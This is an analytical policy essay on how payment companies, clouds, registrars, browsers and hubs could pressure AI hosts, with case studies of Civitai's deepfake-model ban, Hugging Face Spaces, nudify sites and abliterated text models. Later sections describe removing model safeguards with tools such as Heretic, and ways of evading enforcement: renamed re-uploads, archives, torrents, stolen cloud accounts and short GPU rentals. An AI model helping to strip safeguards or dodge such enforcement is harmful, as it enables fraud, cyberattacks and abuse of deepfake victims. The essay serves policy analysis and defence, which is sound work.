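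Suppose a fraudulent agent earns $20 a day, a new identity costs $1, and a blocklist publisher takes three days to list it. Each identity then brings in $60. Even if the publisher listed every new identity within a day, the operator would still take in $20 for each dollar spent.

Names were more valuable to the owners of open relays. The engineering firm wanted to keep receiving mail at the address its customers knew. An AI host is somewhere in between, because a new name is cheap to register but customers have to find it. When the FBI seized booter sites' domains, most of the sites' visitors never reached the replacement domains.

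Under an allowlist, a new name is useless until someone approves it. If approval costs $500, the fraudulent agent has to go undetected for 25 days to recover the fee, while an honest newcomer who makes $5 a day needs 100 days. The fee therefore hurts honest operators more than profitable criminals, and a very high fee could leave only large companies and successful fraudsters on the list. Checking applicants' identities or past conduct would better distinguish honest applicants from fraudulent ones, but it takes time, and a new company has no past conduct to check.

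Owners can also sell approved names, such as ERC-8004 identities, so a buyer could take over an agent with a good record and use it for fraud.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes limiting how much a stranger can take instead of judging whether the stranger is honest. It counts more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchains by October 2026, so checking each one by hand would be slow. Each agent sets how much it will risk on each agent it trusts, and a payment can go through only along a chain of agents with enough trust left. If two honest agents each trust a dishonest one with $10, honest agents can lose at most $20 to it at any one time. Creating thousands of false identities that vouch for one another doesn't raise this limit, because no honest agent trusts them. A prototype kept losses within the limit against up to 10,000 false identities.

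No one trusts a new provider in AgentValve at first, so it pays a fee to one of a few founding members for its first connection. The design relies on these founders being honest. Whoever chose them would have much the same power as the operator of an allowlist.

Allowlists also can't easily keep out agents that look like people. A shop that accepts only approved agents still has to let in human customers, and Comet looks like a human customer using Chrome. To keep unapproved agents out, the shop might have to ask every visitor for proof of being human, which would put off some customers. A business that buys answers from inference providers doesn't have this problem, because it opens each connection itself and knows which company it is calling.

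## Which companies could refuse to serve a noncompliant host?

A fraud victim may never learn which AI host was involved, but the host's suppliers know whom they serve, or at least who pays the bill. Some of these suppliers would be very hard to replace, while others have hundreds of competitors.

### What an AI host has to buy

Heron, the hypothetical inference provider, rents accelerators, the specialised chips that run most large models, from a cloud company. It also has a domain name and uses a content-delivery service, which passes visitors' requests to Heron's servers and absorbs attacks. Customers pay by card. Some use Heron's phone app, and others reach its models through a routing service such as OpenRouter.

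| Intermediary | How concentrated | What it can observe | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Nvidia sells most AI accelerators | The first buyer, seldom the final user | Chinese, second-hand or smuggled chips |
| Server sellers | A few large brands, many resellers | The buyer and the delivery address | Another reseller |
| Clouds | Three American companies have over half the general market, but many smaller firms rent out accelerators | Billing details, amount and pattern of computing | A smaller or foreign cloud, or the host's own servers |
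| Data centres and networks | Thousands of operators | Power use, addresses and volume of traffic | Another operator, perhaps abroad |
| Domain companies | Hundreds of sellers, but one registry for each ending, such as .com | The name and the buyer's contact details | A new name, within minutes |
| Content-delivery services | Cloudflare and a few large rivals | Visitors' addresses and often their requests | A smaller rival, or none |
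| Payment companies | Two main card networks outside China, with many banks and processors under them | Amounts, refunds and disputed charges | Cryptocurrency or a riskier processor |
| App stores | Apple and Google | The app, and whatever a reviewer tries in it | The host's website |
| Routing services | A handful of well-known ones | Requests, answers and errors | An account with the host itself |

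A mail administrator lost very little by refusing messages from a listed server. A cloud company that drops Heron loses Heron's rent, so it will probably hesitate unless it faces legal or reputational risk. Routing services lose less by refusing, because several providers usually offer the same open-weight model and the service can send Heron's requests to another provider. This makes them the closest equivalent to the mail servers that consulted blocklists. But Heron's customers can easily bypass a routing service by opening an account with Heron directly.

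A company that sells domain names might earn $15 a year from Heron. It would hardly notice losing that, but $15 also wouldn't cover the cost of investigating a complaint, so the company might welcome a list that somebody else had already checked.

### The banks behind spam

In October 2010 a botnet sent an advertisement for Viagra. The seller had registered the website's domain with a Russian company. A machine in China directed browsers to the site, another in Brazil served its pages, and a third in Turkey took the order. The buyer's money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later the pills arrived from India.

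For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam and made over 100 purchases from the advertised sites to see who supplied the sites. A few banks processed the payments for 95% of the medicines, replica goods and software that spammers advertised.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains why banks were the weak point. When a customer pays by card, the money goes from the customer's bank through a network such as Visa to the seller's bank. If the customer disputes the charge months later and the seller has disappeared, the seller's bank has to cover it. Many banks therefore refuse sellers they consider high-risk. Companies that accept them may charge 10% or more of each sale, against under 2% for an ordinary shop, and commonly hold back another 10% of revenue for three to six months.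 While a seller could replace a lost domain within minutes for a few dollars, losing a bank could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in held-back revenue and take weeks to fix.

To target a seller this way, a brand owner bought something from the site and sent the evidence to the card network, which could identify the seller's bank. The network warned the bank, and the bank could either contest the complaint or stop the sales. A bank that did neither faced escalating fines, according to Krebs on Security (2012). From June 2011, Visa also required any bank that took on new high-risk online sellers to have $100 million in equity capital, so fewer banks could take on a seller that another bank had dropped.

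Microsoft began filing complaints about counterfeit software in November 2011. Savage (2013) collected the sellers' announcements from that month. One seller told its advertisers that its accounts "were suddenly frozen", and another closed while it looked for a new bank. In January 2012, a leading advertiser wrote that the trade was coming to an end.

McCoy and colleagues had been tracking the banks used by 40 sales operations for two years, so they could observe the effects of the complaints. Complaints severely cut card sales of counterfeit software. Those against online pharmacies were less carefully targeted and did less damage. Even so, some pharmacy operations closed, others turned to riskier payment methods, and fewer customers completed their orders. This wasn't a controlled experiment, because the researchers didn't choose which sellers received complaints, but the sellers themselves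 blamed their banks.

A complaint began with a test purchase, so the payment processors that served the surviving sellers tried to block investigators' orders while letting real customers through. They shared blacklists of suspected investigators, according to McCoy (2016).

Anyone could make a test purchase from Heron too, but finding a rule that Heron had broken would be harder. The card networks' contracts with banks prohibited sales that were illegal in the customer's country, and selling access to an altered model is legal in most places. But payment companies can also refuse legal businesses, as happened when Civitai lost its card payments.

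A payment company might get a host to comply without refusing to serve it. Suppose Heron takes $200,000 a month by card, and its processor reclassifies it as high-risk and raises its fee from 2% to 10%. That costs Heron another $16,000 a month. The processor also holds back 10% of revenue for six months, which ties up $120,000. If the two altered models bring in 3% of Heron's revenue, or $6,000 a month, Heron saves money by deleting them, provided this restores the old terms. If they bring in half its revenue, Heron will keep them and pay the higher fee.

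### Certificate authorities and browsers

A browser checks a website's certificate to make sure it has reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. Browser makers decide which authorities to trust, so each browser in effect comes with an allowlist.

In 2017 Google concluded that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had repeatedly failed to supervise how certificates were issued in its name. It announced that Chrome would stop trusting Symantec's existing certificates in stages during 2018. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, which replaced customers' certificates. In June 2024 Google announced similar action against Entrust after years of compliance failures. But Chrome rejected only Entrust certificates issued after a cut-off date that November, so websites could keep their existing ones until they expired.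 Entrust sold its public certificate business to another competitor, Sectigo, in early 2025.

Both companies gave up the business because a website can't use a certificate that Chrome rejects. Chrome has roughly two-thirds of the browser market, and a shop can't ask most of its customers to install another browser. In the inequality for when compliance pays, *r* × *V* > *C* + *A*, one enforcer's decision raised *r*, the share of business at risk, almost to one. The websites suffered little harm because they had months of warning and could buy certificates elsewhere.

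Google could also check the certificate authorities' work, because Chrome expects them to record new certificates in public logs, where anybody can look for mistakes. Heron's records are private, and its customers can use its answers whether or not anybody else approves of it. If a routing service that accounted for 30% of Heron's sales dropped it, Heron would keep the other 70%.

### Compute providers as enforcers

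Inference providers need processors. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use compute providers somewhat as they use airlines, which must check passengers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse boarding.

Heim and colleagues describe four roles for compute providers. If a country required a licence to run the most powerful models, a provider acting as a *securer* would help protect its customers' models from theft. As a *record keeper*, it would record how much computing each customer used, so that investigators could trace an incident afterwards. As a *verifier*, it would check who each customer was and whether they had the licence. As an *enforcer*, it would refuse to run an unlicensed model, or shut down a system that had started to spread like a computer worm.

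Compute providers already have billing details and basic data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish training a model from running one, and to estimate how much computing the job took. A provider would need access to a customer's code and data to find out what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Future "confidential computing" services might let customers prove such things without revealing the rest of their code and data.

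Usage data wouldn't reveal Heron's altered models, because removing a model's safeguards usually leaves its size and structure unchanged, so the altered model uses processors in the same way as the original. Somebody would have to open an account with Heron, find the altered models and add the company to a blocklist. Heron's cloud provider could then check whether Heron was a customer. If Heron rented through a reseller, as MaxiDed's customers did, the provider might find only the reseller's name.

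Heim and colleagues designed their scheme for customers whose projects cost tens of millions of dollars or more, so Heron would probably be too small to fall under it. Many of the largest AI developers own their data centres or have close ties to the owner, so the provider would be policing itself or a partner. The proposal would also count internal use, but the conflict of interest would remain. Heim and colleagues also warn that AI work could move to countries with weaker rules unless many governments took part.

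### American rules for clouds in late 2026

The United States proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers but appears never to have finished the rule. A presidential order of January 2021 required the Commerce Department to draft it, and an order of October 2023 added a requirement to report foreigners who train powerful models. The department published its proposal on 29 January 2024. According to the National Law Review, American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to identify foreign customers and report any they knew to be training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could also have barred particular people or countries from using American cloud services.

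The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *Executive Order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers* lists the responses as still under review. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, described the rule as unenacted in March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 order. No final rule appears to exist as of early December 2026.

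In 2009 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that export controls barred from buying the best American chips could therefore rent them in another country. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, cites reports that Chinese users might rent the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, which would increase China's supply of advanced AI computing by about 60%.

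The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to sell a significant amount of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places, so exporters and data centres must investigate who owns their customers. A data centre that starts serving such companies after buying the chips also needs a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

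The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". To rate a chip, BIS multiplies the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule just by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings.

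Data centres that were already selling this much to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a business that needs new Nvidia chips every year or two. The government can therefore use the small number of chip makers to influence the much larger number of companies that rent chips out. The same rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries unless the recipient has an American parent. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

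None of this depends on how a customer behaves. Heron can rent a thousand accelerators to run altered models if neither it nor its parent is based in a listed country, while a Chinese company with an excellent safety record would need its data centre to get a licence. But data centres that learn to trace their customers' ownership would find it easier to enforce a list of noncompliant hosts later.

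According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the new rule narrows the 2009 position but does not entirely overturn it. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). A companion bill was still waiting for a Senate vote when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) appeared on 30 July.

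According to IAPS, the Senate version covers only the rental of basic computing infrastructure. The House version seems to also cover finished online services, so BIS might be able to restrict who can use an American company's AI model even if the customer never rents a processor. A separate bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)). Neither act appears to have become law.

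### How much hardware does a model need?

Whether a compute provider's refusal matters depends largely on whether the model fits on a machine that its user already owns. The memory needed for the weights, in bytes, is

number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers often release weights at 16 bits per parameter, but people who run them commonly compress them to four, usually with a modest loss of quality. At four bits, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs 1.4 terabytes. A large accelerator such as Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone nearly fill ten of them.

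Ten accelerators would leave only 10 gigabytes of memory for the text the model is working on, too little to serve many people at once. Accelerators usually come eight to a server, so a provider would more likely use two servers. Their sixteen accelerators have 2,256 gigabytes in total, which leaves 856 gigabytes for customers' requests.

| Parameters | Weights at four bits | Smallest practical hardware for the weights |
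|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | A laptop |
| 30 billion | 15 GB | One consumer graphics card with 24 GB |
| 120 billion | 60 GB | One 80 GB accelerator, or three 24 GB consumer cards |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | Four 141 GB accelerators |
| 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Ten 141 GB accelerators |

Compute providers can't keep anyone from running the models in the first two rows, which include many of the models whose safeguards have been removed. A refusal would inconvenience a hobbyist who wanted to run a 120-billion-parameter model, but it wouldn't stop a company or a determined criminal, who could buy the hardware for much less than a server full of accelerators costs. A refusal could have more effect on the use of models with a trillion parameters or more, because few people own machines that can run them. It could also affect companies that serve smaller models to the public, since a service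 with thousands of customers needs many processors even if each copy of the model fits on one.

The American limit for Chinese customers, about 760 accelerators, is much too high to stop anyone from running such a model. It is enough for 47 copies of the 2.8-trillion-parameter model at sixteen accelerators each. The limit is better suited to hindering the training of new models, which can take many thousands of accelerators for weeks.

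### Ways around a refusal

Somebody who wants to run a large model for a weekend is much harder to stop than Heron. Some marketplaces let owners of spare accelerators rent them to strangers by the hour. At an assumed price of $3 an hour per accelerator, sixteen would cost about $2,300 for 48 hours, and the customer could be gone before anyone complained. Heron would pay about $35,000 a month for the same machines and would need them every day, so losing its supplier would hurt it much more. The marketplaces, as intermediaries, could also check identities. Many of their machines may be unsuitable for the largest models, because splitting a model across several servers requires very fast connections between them.

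Criminals can also break into someone else's cloud account. Identity checks do little to prevent this, because the account belongs to an honest customer who has already passed them. An extra $48 an hour would stand out on a small firm's bill but could go unnoticed for weeks at a company that spends millions. Stolen accounts are less useful to a public inference provider, which would go offline whenever an owner changed a password. People who need only a small model could use one of the exposed Ollama machines for free.

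Hardware needs are also falling. At two bits per parameter, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model would just fit on five accelerators instead of ten, though its answers would probably get worse. Most of the largest open-weight models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, so a user can keep the rest in ordinary server memory, which is cheaper but much slower. This setup might be fast enough for planning an attack, but it would be too slow to serve thousands of customers.

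Better small models may matter more in the long run. Going from 2.8 trillion parameters to 30 billion takes about six and a half halvings. If the model size needed for a particular ability halved every year, an ability that needs ten accelerators today would fit on a consumer card in about six and a half years. If it halved every six months, that would take a little over three years. By then, compute providers could still refuse to run the newest and largest models, but people could use today's most dangerous abilities at home.

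## What has pressure on AI model hosts achieved so far?

The best evidence about pressure on AI hosts concerns sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images or videos of real people. Payment companies, legislators and journalists have pushed model hubs to stop distributing the tools for making them, and researchers have measured some of the results.

Deepfake tools reach their users in a similar way to text models that will help with a cyberattack. A developer releases an open-weight model, volunteers adapt it, and a hub distributes the adapted version to people who couldn't have made it themselves. Deepfakes should be easier to campaign against, because victims can describe the harm, hardly anyone defends the practice in public, and many countries have made it a crime. A host that resists pressure over deepfakes will probably resist it over less visible dangers.

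Deepfakes are a poor guide in other respects. SDXL, a popular image generator, needs only 8 GB of graphics memory, according to Cui, Wu and Zhang's *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), so many people can run it at home. The largest text models need ten or more accelerators. Partial success also does more good against deepfakes. Halving the number of fake nudes would spare many people, but an attack might still happen if half as many people had a model that could help make a biological weapon.

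Pressure can change a host's policy without reducing access or harm. Heron, the hypothetical inference provider, might delete its two altered models after a complaint from its bank. The models would become harder to get only if customers struggled to find them elsewhere, and harm would fall only if those customers then defrauded fewer people.

### Civitai's models of real people

By November 2024 Civitai had about 3 million registered users and 12–13 million visitors a month, according to Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer's *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026). Users bought a currency called Buzz, at 1,000 to the dollar, to generate images or pay other users to make models and pictures. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 of these paid requests from October 2023 to January 2025. At least 323 were for depictions of real people, and some of those were for sexual depictions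 of real people, which Civitai's rules prohibited.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Four-fifths were LoRAs, small add-on files that let an existing image generator reproduce a particular face or style. According to online tutorials, someone with 20 photographs and a good graphics card could make one in about 15 minutes. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women. Some of the people depicted were barely famous; one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The download counts don't show how many people used the models for pornography, or how many images each person made.

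Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people on its site, but not the models that could produce such pictures, so an uploader could post a model of an actress as long as the sample images were not sexual. Civitai enforced its rules on children more strictly. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to make child abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for making photorealistic images of minors.

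### The loss of card payments

In spring 2025 Civitai began tightening its rules under pressure from payment companies, but it still lost its card processor. On 19 May it announced that from that Friday users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership with a card (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). The same month it banned all models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses, citing new laws as well as the payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

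The ban fits the earlier inequality, *r* × *V* > *C* + *A*. Civitai sold small purchases to individuals, most of whom presumably paid by card, so a large share of its income was at risk. The real-person models earned little directly. Hawkins and colleagues found that they had attracted about $1,500 in tips in total, although they must also have brought in visitors who spent money on other things.

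Civitai went on to delete at least 50,000 models of real people. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, kept a record of them and shared it with 404 Media (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). Few campaigns against a host have produced such a clear change of policy. But 404 Media predicted a "major blow" in its headline when Civitai announced the ban, before anyone could measure the ban's effect on abuse.

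### Where the models went

Civitai gave uploaders short notice before removing their models. Volunteers were already organising on the chat service Discord to save copies, and one shared a program that moved models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face by July 2025.

The volunteers gave the copies names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face would not find them. They also built a website where anyone could enter a model's old name or address and get a link to the copy. The models became harder to find for someone newly curious about deepfakes, but anyone who knew about the website needed only one extra step.

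Some other users moved to Tensor.Art, a rival hub, but it later restricted sexual material too. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left Tensor.Art out of its counts of suspect models because the site actively moderated them. Links to models and other deepfake tools on the forum 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, which *It Takes a Forum* (2026) tentatively connects with Civitai's ban. One 4chan user said that a respected maker of LoRAs now shared them only by torrent, a method of passing files directly between users, because the maker was American. The maker had apparently switched to torrents out of fear of the law, but had not stopped distributing the models.

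Cui and colleagues studied 4chan's board for adult requests from late January to early March 2026. Users had posted links to 1,451 models that their makers described as sexual, and 98.7% of the links led to a single archive of models from other sites. Hugging Face or Civitai had deleted 63% of the archive's models at least once, yet all of them could still be downloaded. People were therefore still using the archive to share deleted models nine months after the ban. The study doesn't show what fraction of all deleted models survive, because Cui and colleagues counted only links that still worked.

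A single archive is also easier to target, because its host, network provider and domain company could refuse to serve it. The volunteers would probably have copies ready, though, as they did when Civitai changed its rules. Cui and colleagues withhold the archive's name to avoid sending it visitors.

### What did Hugging Face do?

Hugging Face's content policy already prohibited sexual content made without the consent of the people shown and, more broadly, content published without the consent of the people represented. Hawkins and colleagues thought every model of a real person they found there probably broke the broader rule, while 404 Media saw nothing in the policy that explicitly banned such models.

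Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. A week later, as reported in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Transformer sent the company the addresses of models that were explicitly for making pornography of celebrities. One imitated a teenage-looking actress and had been on the site for almost five months, so it predated Civitai's ban. Hugging Face removed some of the models on the list but left others, along with the accounts that had uploaded most of them. In June 2026, Transformer reported that Hugging Face was hosting tools for making fake nudes of a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet and other senior American politicians.

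Hugging Face could have searched for the copies itself. Wagner and Cetinic's list included each deleted model's hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash even if their names differ, so a hub can compare the hashes of new uploads with those on a list. Changing a file slightly would defeat the check, but the volunteers would have had to do so thousands of times and update their index.

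Hugging Face's enforcement seems to rely heavily on outside reports. In one public exchange, titled *Illegal or restricted content*, its staff told the owner of an image generator that they had flagged the generator after a private complaint about pictures in its gallery. The owner deleted the gallery and asked the staff to restore normal service. Deleting the gallery hid the pictures but would not by itself have stopped anyone from making more.

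That generator was a Space, a program that visitors use through their browsers while it runs on Hugging Face's machines. Unlike a downloaded model, a Space stops working when Hugging Face switches it off.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) used a language model to read the code of the most popular Hugging Face Spaces that produced images or video. Only 3% checked their output for sexual content, and none checked users' requests or uploaded pictures. Bouchaud and Semenzin then asked the nine models behind the top image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated photograph, and seven did. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

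Bouchaud and Semenzin put up image-editing Spaces of their own to learn what people wanted from these tools. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests. About 73% were sexual, and most of those were to undress or sexualise the person in the photograph. Roughly 50 requests involved a child. Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a minimum because they didn't advertise the Spaces as sexual. But every request failed, and people who reworded theirs and tried again would have been counted more than once.

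The report drew political attention within days. France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service that handles reports of online crime (Loupia, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, 2026). Senator Margaret Hassan sent Hugging Face a letter asking how many such tools it had found and removed (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She asked for answers by 20 August, but no reply appears to be public.

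According to Hassan's letter, Hugging Face acknowledged to the press a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers used, and said it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole site. A partial alternative would be to use Bouchaud and Semenzin's method, in which a small research group had a language model read the code of several hundred popular Spaces. Hugging Face could do the same and require a safety filter in those that edit photographs of people. Checking all 1.5 million Spaces would cost far more, but the popular ones probably account for most of the use.

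In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems designed to make intimate images of people without their consent, and on systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making such images. The ban was due to apply from 2 December. The safeguards requirement could cover many Spaces on Hugging Face, although Stan argues that a law aimed at apps will miss the tools there. Regulators would still have to decide whether Hugging Face or the person who built the Space was responsible.

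### Did deepfake abuse fall?

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) examines what happened next on three other sites. The two events were too close together to separate their effects, so the study treats them as one.

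The sites were 4chan and two others that the study calls A and B. Each had separate sections for deepfakes and for other kinds of pornography. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted weekly posts in every section from November 2024 to September 2025. For each deepfake section, they found a weighted mix of the non-deepfake sections that had followed the same trend before 28 April. They used this mix to estimate how many posts the deepfake section would have received if nothing had happened, and compared the estimate with the actual number.

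To check whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if it had been the one affected. A deepfake section ranks first if its gap, relative to the error in its earlier fit, was larger than any other section's.

| Section | Posts a week, compared with the estimate | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Site A, deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
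| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |

Site A also gained 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected, and the AI-generated section of site B gained 11 more. Changes in site B's other two sections were within the normal range. The 4chan result is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because any one of ten sections has a one-in-ten chance of ranking first by chance. 4chan had also been offline for eleven days in April. Not every post on the board concerned deepfakes, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 posts that opened discussions and found that 86% requested deepfakes.

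Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mostly moved activity to other sites, but displacement can explain only part of the increase. MrDeepfakes had accumulated 48,734 posts in about seven years, an average of about 134 a week. Site A alone gained more than five times that. Unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier near the end, most of the new posts must have had another cause.

Better software is a likely cause of the growth in deepfakes. About a third of the deepfakes that Cui and colleagues found on 4chan in early 2026 were videos, and an open-weight generator called Wan made two-thirds of those. A comparison with the sections for ordinary pornography can't show how much deepfakes would have grown as video generators improved. The Act and the shutdown might even have slowed the growth without this method detecting it.

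The timing raises further doubts. Posts on site A began to diverge from the estimate in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote and around the time of a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. The American law's removal duties didn't begin until May 2026, well after the data end, so the study offers little evidence about what enforcing that law might do. It is still good evidence that a new law and the loss of one big site did not produce a visible fall elsewhere.

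Counting posts is also an imperfect way to measure harm, since one person may appear in hundreds of posts and another in a single video that their whole school sees. Cui and colleagues found that 56% of the deepfakes in their 4chan sample depicted people who were not celebrities. Recognisable people made up only 3.6% of the requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded on Hugging Face. Most victims who are not celebrities gained nothing from Civitai's ban. Making a celebrity LoRA takes a collection of photographs, but newer tools can undress or animate a stranger from one picture, so there is no model of that person for a hub to delete.

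Stable Diffusion 2 gives some evidence that obstacles reduce misuse. Stability AI released this image generator in November 2022 after filtering adult images out of its training data. Kamachee and colleagues used three search terms to look on Civitai for sexual images made with each version of Stable Diffusion. They got 128 results for version 2, compared with more than 179,000 for version 1 and 300,000 for the later SDXL. But people who wanted sexual images could keep using version 1, so the filter made version 2 unattractive to them without necessarily reducing the total number of such images.

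### Nudify sites

"Nudify" sites turn a photograph uploaded by a customer into a fake nude, in some cases for as little as six cents. They are closer to inference providers than to hubs, and they need hosting, a domain name and a way to take payments.

In 2025 Craig Silverman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of 85 nudify sites. If both companies refused to serve them, almost three-quarters of the sites would have to move. But the other 23 already operated without either company, and Kiwi Farms stayed online after Cloudflare dropped it. Losing both companies would probably disrupt the sites for a few weeks before they moved to suppliers that vet their customers less.

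Nudify sites also need visitors. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found that YouTube and X sent them more than 5.7 million users between December 2025 and March 2026, according to the OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026). Both platforms have policies against nudify content. Removing the links wouldn't take a site offline or stop customers who already know its address, but it could keep away people who would never have gone looking for it.

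American authorities seized the domains of some nudify sites in June 2026. No traffic figures from before and after the seizures appear to be public. As with the DDoS-for-hire sites, counting only visits to the seized domains could overstate the operation's success, so a useful count would also include visits to replacement sites and competitors.

Mainstream companies can add more abuse than these measures remove. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to generate 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Grok's image generator runs on xAI's own machines, so users didn't need a model hub, a LoRA or a graphics card, and xAI could have blocked the requests itself.

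### Text models with their safeguards removed

Hubs have faced much less pressure over text models that no longer refuse harmful requests. No payment company appears to have forced a hub to delete them, and most of the evidence is about how many of these models exist.

A 2025 study by Bahrad Sokhansanj examined 8,608 models on Hugging Face that had been modified to remove their safeguards. The models complied with 74% of unsafe requests, according to a summary by 10a Labs, so such modifications don't always fully succeed. The most active 5% of makers had produced 60% of the models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", the usual word for a model whose refusals have been removed. The two totals come from different search methods, so the lower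 figure doesn't mean that the number fell.

Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. An abliterated model may help with all three, but its maker can say it was designed only to answer questions. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the process turns a model into "an answering machine". Security researchers also have legitimate reasons to want a model that will discuss attacks.

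In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. The uploader had named it as a model for offensive cyber operations. In November, the same uploader still offered another altered GLM-5.3, without that description in its name, and claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face also still hosted models that other uploaders openly advertised for attacks, including one claimed to have produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

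When a rule depends on what a model is "designed" for, the uploader's description matters a great deal. Hugging Face would probably allow Heron's two altered models if their descriptions mentioned only free speech, but might not allow the same files if the descriptions mentioned hacking. Uploaders can learn this quickly. Hugging Face could instead test what a model does, but many unaltered models would also give some help with hacking, so it would have to decide how much help is too much.

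The removal probably made little difference to access. When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September, the model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In another set of tests, it complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were gone. Anyone with the original weights and enough hardware can remove those safeguards. Weidmann's program, Heretic, reduced the work to a single command when it came out in late 2025. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 new altered models a month before its release and about 338 a month afterwards.

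Hubs might do more by making altered models less convenient. Most users need a compressed version that fits on an ordinary computer, and far fewer people produce those in bulk. One group, which takes requests from the public, made 36% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted. If Hugging Face closed that group's account, others could do the same work, but users might wait longer for new models or have to compress them themselves.

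The growth of software built on altered models also suggests that convenience matters. New projects on GitHub rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before Heretic appeared, at about the time Ollama's library of ready-to-run models was maturing. The instructions for 43% of the projects mentioned Ollama, and those for 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of altered models, available by default in Ollama's library, powered 30% of the projects. Removing that family from the library would be a simple way to test whether a small obstacle reduces use, though developers already have copies and could switch their software to another source.

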